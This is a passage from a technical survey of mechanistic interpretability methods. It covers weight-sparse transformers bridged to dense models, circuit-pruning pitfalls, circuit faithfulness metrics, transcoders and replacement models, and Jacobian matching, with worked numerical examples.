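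A high score doesn't prove that the two models work the same way either, because these measures compare each layer's output, not how the layer computed it. Suppose an attention head in the original adds 3 along some direction of the residual stream, while in the rewired model the MLP layer after that head adds the 3 instead. The stream is identical after the MLP layer, so a comparison there gives a perfect score. But ablating the head in both models removes the 3 from the original and leaves the rewired model unchanged.

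## Comparing mechanisms by intervening on both models

An experimenter can expose a difference like this one by intervening on both models. She changes something in the rewired model, uses the result to predict the effect of the corresponding change in the original, then makes that change and measures its effect. This is the strongest available test of a shared mechanism because the prediction can be wrong.

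The test amounts to causal abstraction with the rewired model in place of the algorithm, so the experimenter has to know which parts of the two models correspond. Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse transformers from scratch and had to build this pairing.

### Training with nearly all weights at zero

The team trained its models on Python code. Every weight is in use at the start. Over the first half of training, the required share of zero weights rises steadily to its target, and after each step the program sets all but the largest entries in each matrix to zero. The team can also widen a model without allowing more nonzero weights, which leaves each neuron with fewer connections. Activations have a milder limit, with only about one in four allowed to be nonzero.

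The sparse model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorize common token pairs. The table is easy to understand, but an ordinary transformer has no separate part like it.

To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. Their pruning procedure gives every node an on-off switch, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel that a component reads or writes. Switching a node off freezes it at its average over the training data. The procedure adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The goal is the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, at which the right answer typically gets a probability of about 0.86.

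The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model of comparable loss. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes badly damaged the sparse model's performance on the task. Part of the size difference comes from measuring size mainly by the number of connections, because a dense model connects nearly every pair of nodes that could be connected.

### How a sparse model closes a string

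The team worked out three circuits by hand, spending roughly a day on each. The simplest one decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. A "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
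2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last position in the text therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

If the classifier is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the opening mark, the last position receives 0.9 or −0.9. The head's query seems not to depend on the text. Fixing it at a constant raised the loss over the whole training distribution by 0.000026 nats per token, about a sixth of the increase from setting it to zero.

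The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task. They are less optimistic about the other two circuits, which are more entangled with the rest of their models.

### An error that dense models share

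The second circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text and averages a signal that is active at every opening bracket. This average serves as a measure of depth:

depth signal = opening brackets so far / tokens so far

A later head predicts two closing brackets if the signal exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.08. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens has a signal of 0.05, and a nested list with two has 0.10, so the circuit gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its signal falls to 0.05 and the circuit treats it as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the flat list raises that list's signal to 0.10, and the circuit treats it as nested.

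Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. On long nested lists, the full sparse model made the predicted error, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on such lists.

This result supports using the sparse model as a stand-in, because the team used its internals to correctly predict how other models would behave on unusual inputs. It is weaker evidence that the dense models also take an average, since a model that tracked brackets in another way could also get the depth wrong in a long list. A sharper test would be to look for a depth signal inside a dense model, check whether it shrinks as the list grows, and see whether restoring it to its earlier strength removes the error.

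The team also found that the sparse and dense models tend to have high losses on the same tokens. Their losses correlate about as strongly as those of dense models with different seeds. This suggests that the two models make similar predictions, but it isn't direct evidence of how either model makes them.

### Building a bridge

To intervene on both models, the team needed to translate a change in one into a change in the other. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder also sets all but its largest outputs to zero.

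Training combines three aims with the usual next-token loss:

1. **Reconstruction.** On the same text, each encoder's output should match the sparse model's actual activity, and each decoder's output should match the dense model's.
2. **Dense to sparse.** The dense model processes the text up to some layer, an encoder translates the result, and the sparse model finishes the job. The prediction should have a low KL divergence from the dense model's own.
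3. **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model goes first, a decoder translates, and the dense model finishes. The same target applies.

The hybrid runs are a form of model stitching, and the reconstruction term guards against stitches that produce a good answer from abnormal activity.

A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to take each layer from one model or the other. Ideally, all these mixtures would predict well. Gao and colleagues train only those that switch models once, so training doesn't directly require a single sparse layer to work in the middle of the dense model.

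### Two edits carried across

The team chose a node in a sparse circuit that seemed both important and easy to interpret. They subtracted its activity on the current prompt from its activity on a contrasting prompt, then used the bridge to convert the difference into a change in the dense model. Suppose the node's activity is 2 on the current prompt, which has a double-quoted string, and −1 on the contrasting prompt, which has a single-quoted one. Suppose also that the bridge maps one unit of this activity to (0.5, −0.2) in two of the dense model's dimensions. The difference is −3, so the experimenter adds (−1.5, 0.6) to the dense model's activity. She can add a fraction of this to see how the effect grows with the size of the change.

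In the first edit, the team gave the dense model a double-quoted string and pushed the translated channel towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

For the second edit, Gao and colleagues used another sparse model bridged to the same dense model. One of its channels is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Pushing the channel towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first edit. They interpret this as partially editing the dense model's representation of the current line's type.

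The edits are direct evidence that the dense model holds the information at the translated place and that its later layers use it. They are weaker evidence about how the model obtained that information. An experimenter could find a quote-type direction without any sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average activity on double-quoted strings from its average on single-quoted ones. If that direction worked equally well, the edit would confirm that the two models share a representation but would not particularly support the sparse circuit. To support the circuit, she would have to test a prediction that depends on its steps, for example that the edit stops working if she blocks attention to the opening mark.

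The second edit may have been weaker because the dense model keeps a second record of the line type elsewhere, because the bridge translates only part of the channel, or because the dense model uses other evidence to choose the colon. Two edits, both chosen by hand, are also too few to show how often such transfers succeed.

A bridge that reconstructs activity well may not transfer edits well. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) fitted linear maps between 20 pairs of language models and used them to steer the smaller model in each pair. The share of variance a map explained was almost uncorrelated with how much the steering helped (−0.07). With only 20 pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, so reconstruction may still matter somewhat. Even so, the result is a good reason to measure the effect of an edit directly.

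### The cost of weight-sparse models

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of the problem is that scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the fastest units on current hardware, which multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an H100, a common AI chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they don't think sparse models can ever be as efficient as dense ones.

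They also list limits on what the circuits explain. Some nodes still serve several purposes, especially in harder tasks. Others carry information in how strongly they are active, so describing only when they are active is incomplete. The tasks are simple, and explaining complex behaviour at this level of detail would take enormous circuits. The team also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their November 2026 survey.

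For these reasons, Gao and colleagues suggest two alternatives to rebuilding a leading model in sparse form. One is to make sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which circuit patterns to look for in larger ones. The other is to bridge a sparse model to a large one only on a narrow kind of text, such as text that involves deception or refusals. The second would give an auditor a more useful stand-in, if she can collect text that triggers the behaviour.

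Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to avoid using a separate model. They approximate each of the original's weight matrices as the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two connects to a few inputs and a few outputs, and an experimenter can ablate it like a neuron. Because small errors could add up when they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2, they fine-tuned the nonzero values.

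This keeps the rewired model much closer to the original's weights, but still only approximates the original. Yan and colleagues score each circuit against the rewired model it came from, and compare methods only if their losses before pruning differ by at most 0.001 nats. This makes the comparison fairer, but an experimenter would still have to test the circuit's predictions in GPT-2 itself.

### Pruned circuits that misdescribe their own model

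A claim about the original depends on a correct account of the rewired model, and in February 2026 Drori reported that the pruning procedure can produce a wrong one. He trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and looked for circuits in three tasks, including choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. He confirmed the main result that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, even when he counted nodes instead of connections, although the advantage was less consistent on one task.

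He then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats, so the "right" word typically got a probability above 0.95. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the procedure does find real behaviour more easily. But a small circuit with a low loss does not prove that the full model contains the mechanism.

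Drori also compared the same nodes before and after pruning. In one circuit, a node distinguishes questions from statements and lowers the score of the question mark accordingly. In the full model, that node's activity at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is a question. In another case, a head in the full model attends from the last word to the name. The pruned version of the head attends equally to every word, and works only because the remaining value nodes are nearly inactive except on names. Someone reading that circuit would miss the attention step that the full model uses.

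The most serious test used new inputs. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the next word should be "him", which refers to Leo. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different seeds and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Many of the 77 circuits averaged close to zero on the same prompts. The 77 circuits had equal losses on the prompts used for pruning but followed different rules, so the pruning loss couldn't be used to tell which ones matched the model.

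These results show a problem with the pruning, and Drori draws no conclusion from them about weight-sparse training. His circuits may also be worse than those of Gao and colleagues, because he replaced the removed nodes with zero instead of their average. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but he later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit is also better supported because Gao and colleagues tested predictions from it on the unpruned model.

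Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined the models without pruning them. They set one nonzero weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a rule for when that weight matters. A weight passed only if its rule also explained most of its effect on text the language model had not been shown. About 15% of the sampled weights passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in a small Pythia.

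This is good evidence that sparse training itself makes weights easier to describe. But most of the nonzero weights failed the test, and a rule for when a weight matters only partly explains what it does. The study also did not try to connect the weights of a sparse model to those of a dense one.

### Ablating random or hostile subsets

Pruning can miss important components when their effects cancel. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 5. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so a circuit that omits them looks complete. Ablating only one changes the score by 5, which shows that both were active. In a large network, an optimizer that always removes everything outside the circuit can find many sets of important components whose effects cancel.

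Researchers who split weights into simpler parts suggest ablating random subsets of the omitted components, or letting an adversary choose the most harmful subset. If the omitted components don't matter, the answer should stay the same either way. An unrestricted adversary could make a faithful circuit fail by exploiting random noise on individual prompts. One solution is to make it choose a single subset for a whole batch of prompts.

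The same remedy might also fix a problem with LayerNorm. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm scales it up more than usual. A few nodes that contribute only a little to the right answer in the full model can then produce it alone. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better to names of the same gender in his larger model but worse in the smaller one, so holding the scale constant is not enough.

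Under a stricter standard called *causal scrubbing*, the experimenter must be able to swap any two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing, and replace an irrelevant node's activity with any value it takes in the training data, without harming performance. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness score, which measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which names the indirect object. Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name. With other reasonable choices of method, such as ablating connections instead of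 whole components or replacing the ablated activity with activity from another prompt instead of an average, the score could rise above 100% or fall below zero.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The first method makes the circuit look perfect although it differs from the full model on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

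There is often no single correct value to replace a component's activity with. Replacing it with zero removes everything the component contributes, so the circuit has to include whatever signals that a name should come next. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences leaves that signal in place, so the circuit only has to produce the right name. The two scores therefore measure success at different tasks.

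A fixed method can also pick the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four automatic methods to find circuits of equal size for four tasks in pretrained language models. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts (or, for the year task, a correct answer). When the replacement activity came from other prompts, the circuit with the better score gave the worse answers in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

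| Search method | Pairs in which the score prefers the worse circuit | Average loss in those pairs (percentage points) | Pairs misranked when the score uses zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% |

The average losses are small, so many of these pairs were nearly tied, and with 100 test prompts some of the reversals may be chance. The high rates for zeros partly reflect the design, because the team always measured the answers using activity from other prompts, which favours a score that does the same. But following the wrong score can cause a large loss, which for Edge-SP averaged 11.8 points in the pairs misranked with zeros.

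Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the unnatural inputs created by ablation. A circuit's components still compute, but the signals they receive from outside it have been replaced, and a worse circuit may happen to be less disrupted by the replacements. To test this, the team selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the full model's signals. In 96 cases, the better circuit then ranked higher on new prompts. Some of these successes are unsurprising, because the search could restore up to 80% of the groups of missing signals. Restoring about 5% was enough in 60 cases, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

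The same ablation may affect a rewired model and its original differently, especially if the rewiring changed LayerNorm or limited the activations. An experimenter could then find different circuits in the two models even if they normally compute the answer in the same way. She should repeat the comparison with at least two kinds of replacement for the ablated activations, and give little weight to a difference that appears with only one.

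### Different circuits, same computation

Two lists of important parts can also differ even when the computation is the same, as with the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia models. In the largest model, two circuits found with equally common tokens shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, while circuits found with tokens of different frequency shared 36.6%. Nearly all of the apparent difference between the circuits for rare and common tokens was therefore noise from the search.

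Connections that appeared for only one group of tokens were not specialized either, since adding them to the shared core helped the other groups 81 to 97% as much as the group they came from. By themselves, these connections couldn't do the task at all. In swapping tests, internal activity from runs with rare tokens and runs with common tokens was also interchangeable.

These tests require care in choosing which connections to include in the circuit. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections, even if the search selected only one. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the extra connections carry information that the selected ones don't. Nearly any two circuits would look interchangeable if the test included those extra connections.

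Draye and colleagues found a 40 to 50% overlap in important heads between GPT-2 and its sparse version, which is therefore weak evidence that the two models use different mechanisms. A better test would ablate every head in GPT-2 except those that are important in the sparse model, check whether GPT-2 still does the task, and then repeat the test in the sparse model with GPT-2's important heads. If both sets of heads work in both models, the low overlap means little. If the sparse model's set fails in GPT-2 while GPT-2's own set of the same size succeeds, the two models probably rely on different heads.

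### A protocol for a rewired model

An experimenter also has to check the parts that the proposed mechanism leaves out. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small network that should compute 3*x* + 2. The node matched to the algorithm passes every interchange test, but two other nodes also affect the answer. The team therefore trains networks so that changing a matched part has the effect the algorithm predicts and changing an unmatched part has no effect. The resulting 86 small transformers have known circuits, which makes them useful for practicing the following procedure.

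1. Write down the claim about the original, including the prompts it covers and the level of detail.
2. Find the mechanism in the rewired model, using several seeds. Test it in the unpruned model on prompts that separate it from rival explanations, as the names of the same gender did.
3. Match the parts of the two models by position, rotation or bridge. Fit any map on separate text and then leave it alone.
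4. Run the original with its activity translated into the rewired model's form and back again, but without an edit. If this already changes its predictions, the map is at fault, and a failed edit would show nothing about the mechanism.
5. Make a few dozen changes in the rewired model, including ablations as well as edits. Use the results to predict the size and direction of each effect in the original, and only then measure them.
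6. Repeat the measurements in the original with random changes of the same size, and with directions found in the original alone.
7. Change the parts of the original that the mechanism leaves out, in random subsets.

The experimenter also needs to know how well such predictions work between ordinary models. In McCann's bracket models, which differed only in their seeds, the effects of ablating matching components correlated at 0.52 to 0.69. A rewired model that reached 0.65 would therefore match the original about as well as an ordinary model trained from another seed. If the rewired model started from the original's weights, a fairer comparison is a copy of the original fine-tuned without the rewiring.

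The string-closing circuit could provide one such prediction. Its attention head has a key that is positive at any opening quotation mark and a query that never changes, so an earlier string with the other kind of mark should divide the head's attention and weaken its preference for the correct closing mark.

| Change | Prediction from the sparse circuit | Result in the original that would count against it |
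|---|---|---|
| Move the quote type from double to single | It closes the string with a single mark | No more effect than a random change of the same size |
| Replace the quote detector's activity with its average | It can no longer tell which mark to use | It still closes strings correctly |
| Put an earlier, finished string with the other kind of mark in the prompt | Its preference for the right mark weakens | It is as confident as before |
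| Ablate random subsets of the parts outside the circuit | The choice of mark hardly changes | The choice often changes |

If the original still closes strings correctly after the second change, it may have a backup that takes over when the detector fails. The experimenter can look for one by ablating the detector together with candidate backups. If she finds one, the circuit describes only part of the original's mechanism, and removing the detector alone would not switch the behaviour off.

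The third change is the easiest to start with because it needs only a new prompt, with no bridge or ablation. She should try it on the full sparse model first, since pruning may have removed whatever makes the model ignore finished strings. If the full sparse model loses confidence and the original doesn't, the original must have some way to ignore the earlier string that is missing from the sparse model.

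## Replacing a model layer by layer

A bridge connects two complete networks. Transcoders replace only the original's MLP layers and learn to reproduce the output of each one.

Matching the original after every layer should constrain the mechanism more than matching only the final loss does. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, that requiring a substitute to be correct after every step limits how far it can diverge. If two sorting algorithms had to have the same memory contents after each operation, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. Bubble sort and the counting method, for example, already differ after their first operation.

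Replacing a whole layer is a much larger change than a swap, though. An MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, and a substitute can compute their combined output in a different way. Its output also matches the original's only approximately, and training enforces the match only on the training data.

A transcoder describes how a layer gets from its input to its output, and that description can be wrong even if the output is right. Olah thinks that he and others underestimated this risk when they moved from describing a network's activity to describing its computation. A clumsy sparse autoencoder is hard to use but won't mislead, because it only describes what a layer's activity contains.

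### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder for an MLP layer with input *x* as

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

TC(*x*) = *Dz* + *c*

Each entry of *z* is the activity of one *feature*. The feature's row in the matrix *E*, its encoder vector, determines how strongly it responds to the input. Its column in *D*, the decoder vector, is what it adds to the output when active. Training minimizes

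‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ × (sum of the features' activities)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most features at zero.

This makes circuits much easier to trace. If we treat LayerNorm's scale as constant, a feature's direct effect on a later feature at the same token is its activity times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. For example, if the activity is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the first feature adds 0.6 to the later feature's input. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. In the original model, the same connection would run through thousands of neurons whose responses change with the input.

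In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. They measured a transcoder's fidelity by how much the model's loss rises when the transcoder replaces the MLP layer, which again tests only the output.

### Features that write to many layers

Networks often amplify the same information over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer has to represent it again each time. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), for example, per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

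Their *cross-layer transcoder* avoids this repetition. Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstructed output of layer 3, for example, is

*D*₁→₃ *z*₁ + *D*₂→₃ *z*₂ + *D*₃→₃ *z*₃

All layers train together to minimize their total squared error plus a sparsity penalty. In the Copenhagen example, the chain shrinks to features in the first layer.

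In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer version doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the cross-layer version's shorter explanation is wrong.

### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a complete *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, because each layer works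 on the imperfect output of earlier layers, whereas the transcoder was trained only on the original's activations.

Other replacement models match the original more often. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on the top token for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and concludes that transcoder quality can't explain why a certain circuit is missing from it. Top-token agreement is too weak to support that conclusion, because a transcoder can get the token right while leaving out a circuit that the original uses.

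To explain individual answers, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and normalisation scales, and freeze both. They also record the transcoder's error at every layer and position and add it back as a constant. If an MLP layer outputs 5 along some direction and the transcoder gives 4.2, the error term adds the missing 0.8.

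The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activity and logits exactly, but that is no evidence that the transcoder is good. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder always output zero, because the error terms would make up the whole difference. The two models can still respond differently to a change. Suppose an experimenter alters an earlier layer and the original's output rises from 5 to 7. The error term stays at 0.8, so the models still match only if the transcoder's output also rises by 2.

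Because the method freezes attention, it also can't explain why the model attends to a particular word. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the method only traces that answer to the earlier "Sally". Draye and colleagues used sparse attention to make the reasons for attention easier to trace.

### Testing the explanation in the original

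Because of these gaps, Ameisen and colleagues treat their findings from the local model as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, their explanation has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

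Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. The team also made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting shifts in activity. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew quickly over further layers, especially in the size of the shifts. Claims that one feature drives another in a nearby layer are therefore better supported than claims about long chains of features.

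Even the short-range figures somewhat overstate how well the models match. The team froze attention in the original too, which removed one way for the models to differ. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly guaranteed, so only the indirect effects really test the match. In the case studies, the experimenters usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

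Larger transcoders matched the original model's top token more often than smaller ones did, but their responses to interventions were no closer to the original's, and possibly slightly further away. Someone who compared only outputs would think the larger transcoders explained the model better.

### Loss recovered

Researchers often grade a sparse replacement by the share of loss it recovers, compared with setting the same activity to zero:

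loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with replacement) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The score depends heavily on how much damage the zeros do. In this example, two replacements raise the loss by the same amount:

| | Replacing the residual stream at one layer | Replacing one MLP layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss (nats) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Loss with zeros | 13.00 | 3.30 |
| Loss with replacement | 3.18 | 3.18 |
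| Rise in loss | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Loss recovered | 98.2% | 40% |

Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison. But a 0.18-nat increase in loss raises perplexity by about 20%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted had the loss expected of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They recommend reporting this equivalent compute because it is easier to interpret than a percentage of an arbitrary gap. For a stand-in, the rise in loss in nats and the KL divergence from the original are also more useful than the percentage.

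### A layer rewritten in English

Zeroing is still a useful minimum standard. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether a layer's output can be computed from written descriptions of a transcoder's features. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. One language model wrote a short description of each feature. Another used the description to predict how active the feature would be on the last token of a passage. Paulo and Belrose then fed these predictions into the transcoder's decoder in place of the real activity.

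Pythia's loss on the test prompts was 3.19 nats. Swapping in the transcoder alone raised it to roughly that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data. When all the features were predicted from their descriptions, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15% of the data, which was about as bad as setting the transcoder's output to zero.

False alarms were the main cause of the failure. The predictions correctly identified inactive features about 80% of the time, but each token has 32,736 inactive features. This produced more than 6,500 false alarms per token, compared with 32 features that should have been active. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as in reality, which removed most of the false alarms but also many correct predictions. Rescaling with the features' true activity on the test texts worked better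 than zeroing, so part of the failure came from poor calibration.

### Dictionaries trained on the final output

A layer's activity may contain a lot that the rest of the network never uses, and a sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct all of it can waste features on unimportant details. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the model's final output. They inserted each autoencoder into GPT-2's residual stream, kept GPT-2's weights fixed, and minimized the KL divergence from the original model's predictions plus a sparsity penalty.

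They suspected that such an autoencoder could find another route to the same output, for example by setting off a later layer's response that GPT-2 normally uses for something else. They therefore trained a third kind that must also keep the activity of all later layers close to the original's:

KL divergence + sparsity penalty + β × (mean squared error in later layers)

The team compared three autoencoders that gave nearly the same loss when inserted about halfway through the smallest GPT-2, which had a loss of 3.139 nats without them.

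| Trained to preserve | Rise in loss (nats) | Active features per token | Error in later layers | Features found with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own activity | 0.145 | 69.4 | Lower | Similar |
| The final output | 0.144 | 27.5 | Much higher | Quite different |
| The final output and later activity | 0.125 | 36.8 | About the same as in the first row | Similar |

The autoencoder trained only on the output needed less than half as many features as the first for the same loss, but it disturbed GPT-2's later layers much more. A large error there doesn't prove that the computation changed, since some of it could be a difference in scale. The result with another seed is stronger evidence, because many different sets of features produce nearly the same predictions, and the output alone can't identify the set that GPT-2 uses. Adding the later layers to the target fixed most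 of this and kept most of the reduction in features. Both methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary one.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the gain in loss with less compute. He trained autoencoders the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, while still requiring them to reconstruct their own layer. This closed 20 to 50% of the remaining gap in loss. He also found that the KL term alone made reconstruction worse, and he gives the same explanation, that several routes through the model fit the output. Some scores on tests of the features' usefulness rose and others fell, so the lower loss did not reliably mean better features.

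Two of the researchers behind the end-to-end method have since worked on decomposing the weights directly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model into many simple pieces that, with a remainder, add up to the original matrix. They train the decomposition so that, for each input, a few pieces are enough to produce the output, even if an adversary chooses which of the others to ablate. They report that their pieces are more robust than transcoders trained end to end when test conditions differ from training conditions. Because the pieces are parts of the original model's weights, the method removes one source of doubt that applies to every transcoder. But the model has only 67 million parameters, and much of how the pieces interact is still unexplained.

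### A memory the original doesn't have

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can go wrong even within a single layer. The original turns every number in a list into its absolute value, using two ReLU units for each:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

When the training inputs are random lists, a transcoder easily finds these same units. Olah then made one list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), 5% of the training data. The transcoder added a feature that recognises *p* and writes out the whole answer:

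*p* × ReLU(λ *p*·*x* − *b*)

With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, the feature outputs (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) when the input is *p* and nothing when only one or two of the three entries are 1. The ordinary features for those entries shifted so that they stay off when *p* appears. This lowers the sparsity penalty because *p* now activates one feature instead of three. Olah found that the effect depends on the product of the repetition and the sparsity pressure, so neither is enough alone.

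The original treats *p* like any other list. A researcher reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original had memorised *p*, even though the transcoder gives the right output for *p*. Real text is full of repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations, and a language model may well have memorised some of them. A memorising feature in a transcoder could therefore reflect memorisation in the original model or be an artefact of the transcoder.

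### Matching the Jacobian

The two explanations differ in how the output would respond to a small change in the input. In the original, nudging the first number changes only the first output. The memorising feature adds up the first three numbers, so nudging any one of them changes all three outputs. A *Jacobian* is a table of these responses, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three entries at *p*, using the values above, the tables are:

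| | Original | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6, even though the outputs are identical. Olah proposes adding this sum to the training loss. Computing the full table for a real MLP layer would take far too much computation, but comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to nudges in random directions gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the extra term removed the memorising feature and left the others only slightly distorted.

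Olah warns that a transcoder can exploit the sparsity penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the penalty, but they change the Jacobian a lot. A penalty that comes closer to counting active features, whatever their strength, reduces the advantage of such features.

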